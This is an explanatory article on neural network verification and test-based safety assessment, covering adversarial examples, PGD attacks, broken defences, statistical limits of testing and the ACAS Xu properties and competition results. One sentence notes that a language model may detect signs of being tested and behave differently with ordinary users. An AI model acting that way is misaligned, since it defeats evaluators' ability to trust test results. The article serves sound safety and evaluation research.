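# Verified properties and benchmarks in assessing the safety of neural networks

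## Networks, test sets and safety properties

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove how a neural network will behave for every input in a given range. A proof might establish, for example, that the network in an aircraft's collision-avoidance system never gives the advice "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is straight ahead and closing in. The more common way to assess a network is to test it by running it on a collection of examples and counting its mistakes. Both methods provide evidence about safety, but they support different claims.

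### A trained network is a function

Once trained, a neural network is a fixed function that multiplies, adds and compares its input numbers to produce output numbers. For an image classifier, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, trucks and airplanes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a network that classifies them takes in 3,072 numbers. It returns ten scores, one for each class, and the class with the highest score is its answer.

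The computation runs in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by constants (the weights), adds further constants (the biases), and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. Training sets the weights and biases, and afterwards they stay as they are. The most common nonlinear function in this field is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

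It leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. The smallest example given by Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, has one input and computes max(0, 2x + 1), so an input of 3 gives 7 and an input of −2 gives 0. A slightly larger network, from *Learning to Split* (2025), has two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

For the input (0.3, 0.7), the first ReLU receives 0.6 and outputs 0.6. The other receives −0.4 and outputs 0. The network's output is −0.6. Practical networks have far more units, but each ReLU in them performs the same simple operation.

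A network is only approximately a fixed function, because computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the number format and the order of operations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*). Verification methods generally reason about the exact mathematical function, which can differ slightly from the program that runs in a product.

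### Accuracy on a test set

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the usual way to score a network as a trick: split the data into a training set and a test set, let model builders do anything they like with the training set, and rank the models on the test set. The test set is a fixed collection of labelled examples held back from training. Accuracy is the share of those examples for which the network's answer matches the label.

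CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. The best ordinary network that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists for it is 99.5% accurate, so it misclassifies about 50 images.

### Adversarial examples

A network with a score like that can still fail when its input is changed very slightly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would make it give a wrong label of their choosing. Finding the smallest change is hard, so they approximated it with a numerical optimiser. For every network and image they tried, they found an altered version that the network misclassified and that a person could hardly tell from the original. They named these altered inputs adversarial examples.

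One of their networks, a small classifier of handwritten digits, had an error rate of 1.54% on its test set. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a typical size of 0.065 per pixel reduced its accuracy on its training images to 0%. Larger random changes had far less effect. The network made no errors when the images had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and it misclassified 4.3% of them when the standard deviation was 0.3.

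Adversarial examples almost never occur by chance, although there seems to be one close to nearly every image. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that they are so improbable that a test set rarely or never contains one, which could explain how a network does so well on the test set and so badly on near-copies of the same kind of image. They added that they did not really understand how often adversarial examples occur.

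The weakness remains after more than a decade of research. Researchers now look for adversarial examples with standard search procedures, known as adversarial attacks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe a CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on the ordinary test images and 0% under an attack that could shift each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range. Training a network to resist attacks helps considerably but somewhat reduces its accuracy on ordinary images. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison classifies 93.6% of the ordinary images correctly and 75.28% under attack with the same 8/255 limit.

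### Local robustness

What one would like is for small changes to an image to leave the network's answer alone. Researchers make this exact as follows. A network f is locally robust at an input x, with perturbation radius ε, if

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε: argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x)

Here argmax f(x) is the position of the highest score, which is the predicted class, and ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single input value. The formula requires the network to put x′ in the same class as x whenever no input value changes by more than ε.

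For images, ε is usually written as a fraction of 255, because a digital image typically stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts these values on a scale from 0 to 1, so one step of brightness is 1/255. A radius of ε = 2/255 lets each value move by at most two steps, which is less than 1% of the full range. Changes this small are very hard to see, but they can still change a classifier's answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier, by altering the values in a photograph by about one step each. They argue that a classifier has no good reason to react to differences finer than the image format can record.

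The changes are small, but each value can change independently of the others, so the number of combinations is enormous. Even in whole steps alone, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to five options: two steps down, one down, no change, one up or two up. That makes up to 5³⁰⁷² different images around a single photograph, a number with 2,148 digits. The formula also covers all the fractional values in between, so nobody can check such a region by running the network on every image in it.

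The formula requires the class to stay the same, not to be correct. A network that classifies a picture of a cat as a dog, and does the same for every near-copy of it, is locally robust at that picture. Some researchers include the correct answer in the definition. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023), for instance, requires every input in the region to receive a given target class. If the target is the correct label and the network classifies the original image correctly, the two definitions are equivalent.

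### Properties

Local robustness is the most studied example of a property. A property, or specification, consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet whenever the inputs meet theirs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write this as

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

where X is a set of inputs and Y is a set of acceptable outputs. For local robustness, X is the region of radius ε around the image, and Y contains every list of scores in which the original class comes out on top.

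X can also be defined without an example from a data set. The aircraft requirement mentioned at the start belongs to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that has been used as a test case for verification longer than any other. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the network as taking five measurements of the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft and returning one of five pieces of advice. The engineers who designed the software wrote down nine properties. In the one about an approaching aircraft, X is the set of measurements that describe an intruder directly ahead and moving closer, and Y is every output except "clear of conflict".

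It is sometimes possible to prove that an ordinary program is correct. Alan Turing did this in 1949 for a routine that computes factorials, because "factorial" has a mathematical definition to compare the program with. Albarghouthi points out that nobody has such a definition for recognising a cat, and that people use neural networks for such tasks precisely because the definition is missing. Researchers can still specify particular things that a network should or should not do, and prove that it meets those requirements.

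A property is a statement about every input in a region, so a single input in X whose output falls outside Y makes it false, however well the network does everywhere else. Such an input is called a counterexample. An adversarial example, for instance, is a counterexample to local robustness. A test score describes only a finite sample, and one more error on the CIFAR-10 test set lowers a network's accuracy by just 0.01 percentage points.

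The test score reflects performance on a wider range of inputs, though. Ten thousand test images show ten thousand different scenes, whereas local robustness at one photograph of a cat does not guarantee that the network will correctly classify a second cat photographed from another angle.

### Verifiers and their verdicts

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and tries to prove the property or to find a counterexample, usually by calculating limits on what the network can output. Its two definite verdicts are "sat" and "unsat", short for satisfiable and unsatisfiable. Newcomers often read them the wrong way round, because the question that the verifier answers is a description of failure:

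is there an x ∈ X with f(x) ∉ Y?

Sat means that some input violates the property, and unsat means that no input does, so the property holds.

Both verdicts are possible for the two-input network from earlier. Suppose that an output of −0.5 or lower is dangerous, and that both inputs can be anything from 0 to 1. The verdict is sat, since (0.3, 0.7) gives −0.6. Now suppose x₁ is limited to values from 0 to 0.2. Then ReLU(2x₁) is at most 0.4, and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at least 0, so the output cannot go below −0.4 and the verdict is unsat. This argument covers infinitely many inputs and doesn't require running the network on any of them.

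Verifiers can also run out of time or answer "unknown", so users need to know how far to trust an answer and how often to expect one. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it would settle every property of the kind it handles. Safety depends mainly on soundness, because an unsound verifier can report that a dangerous network is safe, while an incomplete one leaves some properties undecided. Many verifiers are incomplete by design because they save time by calculating cautious limits on the network's output. As *FAME* (2026) explains, these limits may be too loose to prove a true property, in which case the verifier answers "don't know".

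A verifier can easily be sound without being complete, or the reverse. A program that answered "unknown" to everything would be sound but useless. A program that runs an adversarial attack and reports the property as proved whenever the attack finds nothing is not sound, because the attack may have missed a violation. Szász and colleagues class such a program as complete, because their definition only requires a complete verifier to confirm every property that is true. Liu and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a complete verifier must never answer "unknown" and must report only real violations.

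### Two meanings of "benchmark"

In most of machine learning, a benchmark is a test set and the ranking of networks it produces. People who build verifiers use the word differently. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark as a set of related instances, each consisting of a property, a network and a time limit. Their example is a classifier of handwritten digits with 100 input images, each of which produces one proof task. The names "test set" and "verification benchmark" distinguish the two meanings more clearly.

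Unlike a test-set score, which measures the network, a score on a verification benchmark measures the verifier. A high benchmark score doesn't show whether the networks are safe, because the competition awards a verifier ten points either for correctly proving a property or for finding a valid counterexample.

An assessment is benchmark-free when its result does not depend on the choice of examples. Accuracy does not meet this definition, since another 10,000 photographs would give a somewhat different figure. A proof of the ACAS Xu property is benchmark-free because its input region comes from the engineers' description of a situation in the air, so changing the data set would not alter the result on a given network. Local robustness is only partly benchmark-free. A proof for one photograph holds regardless of what else is in the test set, but researchers usually report certified accuracy,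 the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which they have such a proof. Certified accuracy depends on the test set just as ordinary accuracy does.

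## What a test score or a failed attack can establish

A network that gets every test example right may still fail on inputs outside its test set. But if the examples are a fair sample of the inputs it will receive in use, a perfect score limits how often it can fail.

### The bound from a clean test

Suppose that a network fails on an unknown share p of inputs, and that a tester draws n inputs independently and at random. Each one passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, a run of 1,000 passes would have a probability of about 0.00004, so a tester who sees such a run can safely reject a failure rate of 1%. By convention, statisticians reject every rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the 95% upper bound, which solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

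p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 10,000 clean tests the bound is 0.0002995, or about 3 failures in 10,000. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but these tests cannot establish that. One failure in 10,000 tests raises the bound to nearly 5 in 10,000. Bounding the rate at one in a billion takes about three billion clean tests.

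Real networks rarely complete a test without errors. The best CIFAR-10 network from the previous section makes about 50 mistakes on 10,000 images, so its failure rate is between roughly 0.37% and 0.66% with 95% confidence.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Some systems need to be far more reliable than that. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write that the most frequently quoted requirement is for civil airliners, at fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. The requirement excluded software faults, which they consider unreasonable. They also show that the figure is less excessive than it looks, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

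Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test whether software is reliable enough for life-critical use. Their example is a control program that reads its inputs ten times a second and may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. That allows 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input, or one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. A tester running a single copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies in parallel would still expect to wait 114 years. One observed failure would then give only a crude estimate of the rate.

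Testing is more practical if the system seldom receives an input and the tester can work much faster than real time. For a program that takes one input a day, at a tenth of a second per test, Butler and Finelli get an expected test time of 1.32 years. Flight control systems receive inputs far more often, as do camera-based systems that process many images a second. The tester also has to know whether each answer is right. Running a network three billion times may be feasible, but collecting three billion fresh examples with correct labels is much harder.

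Programmers normally fix faults as they find them, but extrapolating from the improvement doesn't get around the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.00077 after six. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

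The other idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version failed independently on one input in a million, two would fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

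They also approached the question from the side of a person deciding how much to trust a program. Someone who starts with no opinion about its reliability and then sees t₀ hours without failure should put the chance of a further t failure-free hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and there is no strong prior reason to trust it, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failure is one half, and the chance that it will run another million is about one in a thousand. A person with strong reasons to trust the program can be more confident, but mostly because of those reasons. For example, a tester who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, and can test for only 1,000, must essentially believe the program meets that target before testing begins.

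Engineers have drawn different conclusions from this. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that life-critical computing requires formal mathematical validation. The international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level. But another part of the standard recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out.

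### Copies and wrong labels

The 3/n bound is also a best case. It assumes that the tests are drawn independently from the distribution the network will meet in use, that nobody chooses inputs to make the network fail, and that the tester can recognise a failure.

Independence fails when test examples closely resemble examples that the network learned from. This happens in malware detection, where some researchers turn malicious programs into images and train classifiers to sort them into families. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) found that, on every data set, classifiers were right on 94.1% to 100% of the test images that had a near-duplicate in the training set. Removing the duplicates lowered the scores. Because this also made the training sets smaller, the researchers varied the training sets separately and confirmed that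 the loss of the duplicates caused the drop. On one data set, Dumpware10, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

Labels can be a bigger problem. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has been the main benchmark for image recognition for more than a decade. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had a trained team relabel the images on which researchers usually report accuracy. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, a third of the images show objects from more than one class, and 3.8% show nothing from any class. Researchers can't measure a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 with labels this unreliable.

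### New photographs from the same source

A test set can also differ from the inputs a network receives in use, even when its makers try hard to prevent that. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs of a similar period from the same website, Flickr, and had crowd workers check them under the original instructions. They also built a new test set for CIFAR-10 from its original source.

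Every network did worse on the new images. The best ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The best CIFAR-10 network's fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, nearly tripling its error rate. The 95% confidence interval for that network's original accuracy, 98.1% to 98.6%, was accurate enough for images from the original source, but it did not indicate how the network would perform on images from a slightly different source.

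To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts. Write L_S and L_S′ for the error rates on the old and new test sets, and L_D and L_D′ for the error rates on the full populations behind them. Then

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The difference L_D′ − L_S′ is sampling error. With 10,000 new images, it is at most about one percentage point at 95% confidence, far too little to explain a drop of eleven points. The difference L_S − L_D measures how far researchers have tuned their networks to the old test set by using it repeatedly. Recent networks lost the least accuracy, which is evidence against tuning as the cause, because tuning should have made them lose the most. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones for ImageNet, and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

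That leaves L_D − L_D′, a difference between the two populations of images. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, they recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly, so a small choice about which photographs to accept changed scores by about eleven percentage points.

The gap persisted in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), where 36 networks averaged 79% accuracy on the standard ImageNet images and 72% on the set that Recht and colleagues built. Some of the remaining errors come from bad labels. The networks averaged 23% on the images in the newer set that a screen flagged for frequent failures, but 45% on the flagged images whose labels the researchers had verified.

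The ranking of networks is much more stable than their scores. Recht and colleagues found that the order hardly changed, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the same large drops in score and stable rankings on newer alternatives to ImageNet. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that rewording the questions lowers language models' accuracy but leaves their order largely the same. Stable rankings help someone choose between two networks, but a safety claim usually depends on how often a network fails, which changes from test to test.

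### Right once and right every time

A network that draws its answers partly at random can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how often leading language models are right every time. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. At least three of four people had to solve the original question in each family, which typically took about a minute.

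Each model answered each question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times. The same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Small differences on a single try became large over sixteen. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on sixteen.

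If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get all sixteen right only about 61% of the time. The leading models do better because their mistakes are concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly on 97.8% of single tries and got all four tries right 97.5% of the time, so repeating a question provided little new information.

Changing the question slightly was a more demanding test. A model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on the variants. Gemini 4 Carbon answered all four questions in a family correctly 80.5% of the time, compared with the 77.4% expected if its results on the four questions had been unrelated. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three questions in that family produced 11 wrong answers in total, so a tester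 who used only one of those three would have had little reason to expect the failures on the fourth.

These percentages do not estimate how often the models fail in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues deliberately made the exam harder for models than an ordinary sample of easy questions by keeping only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. The arithmetic still applies beyond this exam. A service that needs sixteen correct answers in a row is much less reliable than its single-answer score suggests, and 3,264 answers to 544 questions provide much less evidence than 3,264 independent tests would.

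Language models present a further difficulty because a model that detects signs of being tested may behave differently than it does with ordinary users.

### Searching for failures

An attacker deliberately searches for inputs that make a network fail. In the previous section's images, random noise barely affected a digit classifier, but smaller, carefully chosen changes defeated it completely. Suppose a network errs only when 100 particular pixel values all move in the wrong direction. A change that moves each value up or down at random does this with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹, so no practical amount of random testing would find the failure, while someone who knows which way to push each value can find it at once.

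The standard way to work out those directions is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses a loss L, a number that gets larger as the network's scores move away from the correct class. For each pixel value, the gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. PGD moves every value a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, and then brings back any value that has gone too far:

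x ← clip(x + α · sign(∇ₓL))

The clip operation keeps each value within ε of the original and inside the valid range for an image. If a pixel's original value is 100 on the 0-to-255 scale and ε is 8, the value can move between 92 and 108. Starting from 100 with a step of 2, it reaches 108 after four steps if the gradient keeps pointing upwards, and clipping undoes any further increase. The search succeeds when the predicted class changes. Otherwise it stops after a set number of steps, often 20 or 100, and may start again from another random point in the region. PGD with a single step is essentially the method Goodfellow and colleagues used to change GoogLeNet's prediction.

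PGD follows the local slope, so it can miss a failure elsewhere in the region. A one-input example makes this clear. Let x range from 0 to 1, and suppose that a classifier keeps the right answer as long as

g(x) = 1 − ReLU(10x − 8)

is positive. At x = 0.95, g is −0.5 and the classifier is wrong. A search that starts at x = 0.5 never gets there, because g equals 1 everywhere below 0.8 and the gradient is zero. It could run for a million steps without moving. A random start would help only if it landed above 0.8.

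Researchers usually report accuracy under attack, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the attack finds no adversarial example. Some of those images may have adversarial examples that the attack missed. True robust accuracy, the share of images for which none exists, can therefore be lower than the reported figure but never higher. Certified accuracy, which counts only images with a proof, limits it from below:

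certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

A weaker attack gives a looser upper limit. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists results for a CIFAR-10 network that classifies 86.36% of ordinary images correctly. The same network scored 60.44% under the weakest attack in the comparison and 48.10% under the strongest. Adding more test images would not correct for a weak attack, because the 3/n bound applied to failed attacks would limit only how often that particular attack succeeds.

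### Defences that stronger attacks broke

Many defences of image classifiers have looked strong because the attacks on them were weak. Some of these defences make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples, an effect known as gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. A defence might, for example, round every pixel value to one of a few levels before classifying the image. A tiny change then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD makes no progress. An attacker can avoid this problem by calculating the gradient as if the rounding were a smooth function and trying the resulting image on the real system.

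Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, traces how often this has happened. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues identified obfuscated gradients as a systematic weakness and broke seven defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Researchers responded by recommending adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs for the particular defence. But in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues showed that new adaptive attacks broke many recent defences, even though their inventors had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks.

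Diffusion-based purification, a popular defence, uses an image generator to clean up an input before classification. According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that its apparent robustness collapses once the attacker calculates the gradients correctly and accounts for randomness in the cleaning process. Earlier evaluations had used faulty gradients and too few random draws.

This makes a failed attack weaker evidence of robustness when the defence is new, when its inventors ran the attack, or when the defence interferes with gradients, but it does not prove that the next defence will fail.

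### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to make evaluations depend less on the user's skill and effort. It combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. A third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the class. The fourth, Square Attack, randomly changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. It needs no gradients, so masking them does not stop it. Talluri reports that when Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-test more than 50 defended models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

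RobustBench is a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. Its organisers wanted to find out which ideas from more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness work. Testing every model with the same attack makes the results comparable, but designers could end up with defences that resist AutoAttack specifically. The organisers therefore also accept results from adaptive attacks and publish the best known figure for each model. They restrict which kinds of model can enter, because a standard attack gives useful results only for defences it can properly test.

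In July 2026 Bunzel counted 186 defended models in RobustBench's four main rankings, none dated later than 2024. The averages show how much room is left:

| Images and limit on changes | Models | Mean accuracy on ordinary images | Mean accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, overall size 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
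| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

"Overall size" means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The model with 75.28% accuracy under attack still leads the first ranking. That figure remains an upper limit. Talluri cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

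The rankings also cover only particular kinds of change. Dai and colleagues, whose work Talluri summarises, tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Each model's worst result was below random guessing. A high rank is therefore evidence that a model can handle small changes to pixel values, but much weaker evidence that it can handle rotated images or altered colours.

### What tests do well

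Testing is much better at refuting a safety claim than at establishing one. A single counterexample is enough to refute it, whether it came from a test set, PGD or a lucky guess, and anyone with the network can confirm it by running that input. For the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, the attacks produced adversarial examples for about 1,830 of the test images that it otherwise classifies correctly. Each example proves that the model is not robust on that image. The attacks failed on the other 7,528 correctly classified images, but adversarial examples may still exist for them.

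Test sets are also good at estimating average performance, which is most of what users of many products care about. If the sample is representative, 10,000 examples estimate the true accuracy to within about one percentage point, whatever that accuracy is. Proofs about inputs close to individual images do not provide such an estimate.

Not every dangerous task requires a failure rate as low as one in a billion, because the right target depends on what the system replaces. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons make mistakes fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients, and it could operate in situations where a human surgeon could not. It is often practical to show that a system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, which takes about 3,000 representative trials without a failure.

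Finally, people can test requirements, such as recognising a cat, that have no mathematical definition to give a verifier. In under a minute, a person can count the mugs without steam in a picture and mark a model's answer right or wrong.

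## Writing a safety requirement as a formal property

A verifier cannot use the sentence "there is no need to turn if the other aircraft is far away and slow". Someone must decide what distance counts as far, what speed counts as slow and what condition the network's output must satisfy, and then write them in a language the verifier accepts. These decisions determine how useful a proof is, and it is easy to get them wrong without noticing.

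### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Its designers originally computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the table needed more than 2 GB of memory, which raised concerns about certified aircraft hardware. A set of neural networks could do the same job in less than 3 MB, and early results suggested the change would not compromise safety.

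The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers of 50. Its five outputs are scores for clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advice with the lowest score, whereas the image classifiers in the earlier sections output the class with the highest score.

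Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks because a fault could lie between the simulated points, so they defined ten properties and tried to prove them.

### From words to a query

In words, property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when an intruder is distant and much slower than one's own aircraft. Katz and colleagues defined "distant" as at least 55,947.691 feet away (about 9.2 nautical miles) and "much slower" as an own speed of at least 1,145 feet per second (about 780 mph) with an intruder speed of at most 60 feet per second (about 41 mph). The threshold is 1,500.

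These bounds leave one side of each range open. The other side comes from the conditions under which the system is supposed to work, which Bak and Tran (2022) list in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*:

| Input | Operating range | Range in property 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft | 55,947.691 to 60,760 ft |
| Angle to the intruder | −π to π | −π to π |
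| Intruder's heading, relative to one's own | −π to π | −π to π |
| Own speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 1,145 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 0 to 60 ft/s |

The last column is the input region X, a box with five dimensions. The property is then

for all x ∈ X: score of "clear of conflict" ≤ 1,500

Because a verifier searches for a counterexample, the query is the negation of the property:

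there is an x ∈ X with score of "clear of conflict" > 1,500

The input condition stays as it was, and only the output condition flips. In VNN-LIB, the common language for such queries, property 1 looks like this:

```
(assert (>= X0 55947.691))   ; distance
(assert (<= X0 60760.0))
(assert (>= X1 -3.141592))   ; angle to the intruder
(assert (<= X1 3.141592))
(assert (>= X2 -3.141592))   ; intruder's heading
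(assert (<= X2 3.141592))
(assert (>= X3 1145.0))      ; own speed
(assert (<= X3 1200.0))
(assert (>= X4 0.0))         ; intruder's speed
(assert (<= X4 60.0))
(assert (>= Y0 1500.0))      ; clear-of-conflict score
```

X0 to X4 are the inputs and Y0 is the first output. Each comparison sign comes before the two terms it compares, and everything after a semicolon is a comment. Any values that satisfy all eleven lines are a counterexample, so property 1 holds if the verdict is unsat.

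If someone forgot to flip the inequality in the last line, the verifier would search for a distant, slow intruder with a score of at most 1,500. It would return sat for almost any network, and its example would be an input on which the network behaves well.

Small choices in the file also affect what a proof covers. The exact negation of "at most 1,500" is "more than 1,500". Using "at least 1,500" makes the query slightly stricter than the property, because a score of exactly 1,500 counts as a violation, but it avoids strict inequalities, which some verifiers cannot read. The file also cuts π off at 3.141592, as Katz and colleagues do in several other properties, so a proof would not cover the last 0.0000007 radians on either side. If the network was trained on rescaled inputs, as networks usually are, the query needs the same rescaling.

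Other properties need more than one inequality for the output. Property 3 requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Its negation is that "clear of conflict" does have the lowest score, which takes four comparisons joined by "and", one for each alternative. Property 5 requires that the network advises "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. It fails if any other advice scores lower, so its negation takes four comparisons joined by "or". The English versions leave ties between scores undefined, but the formula must specify how to treat them.

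### What the numbers leave out

A formal property can be much narrower than its description. In property 3, an intruder "directly ahead and moving towards" one's own aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and flying at 960 feet per second or more, while one's own aircraft is flying at 980 or more. The two are closing at more than 1,900 feet per second and will meet in less than a second unless one of them turns. The system gives new advice once a second, and a strong turn changes the heading by only three degrees in that time. A proof of property 3 rules out a glaring mistake at the last moment, but it does not cover an intruder 5,000 feet away, when a turn could still help.

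Property 1 has a different gap, because it limits a score without determining which advice has the lowest score. The aircraft follows the lowest-scoring advice, so a network can satisfy property 1 and still advise a turn. Property 2 covers the same inputs and requires that "clear of conflict" never has the highest score, which would make it the worst advice. Many of the networks that satisfy property 1 violate property 2.

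### The results in 2017 and 2026

Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, took 394,517 seconds to prove property 1 on 41 networks, about 2.7 hours per network, and timed out on the other four. Property 6, which requires one particular network to output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, took 50 hours.

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, still uses the same networks and properties. In 2026 the organisers allowed 116 seconds per instance. Ladner and colleagues report that three verifiers (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) settled all 186 instances, proving 139 and refuting 47. Vibecheck proved property 6 in 8.4 seconds. The gain comes partly from newer hardware, since all three ran on machines with a graphics processor, and partly from better proof algorithms.

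The competition publishes its results by instance number. Read in the order of the properties, they compare with the original results as follows:

| Property | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 45 proved |
| 2 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 6 proved, 39 refuted |
| 3 | 42 proved | 42 proved, 3 refuted |
| 4 | 42 proved | 42 proved, 3 refuted |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10 | 4 proved | 4 proved |
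| 7 | timed out | refuted |
| 8 | refuted | refuted |
| Total | 130 proved, 36 refuted, 5 timed out | 139 proved, 47 refuted |

The totals differ partly because the competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, while Katz and colleagues left some networks out.

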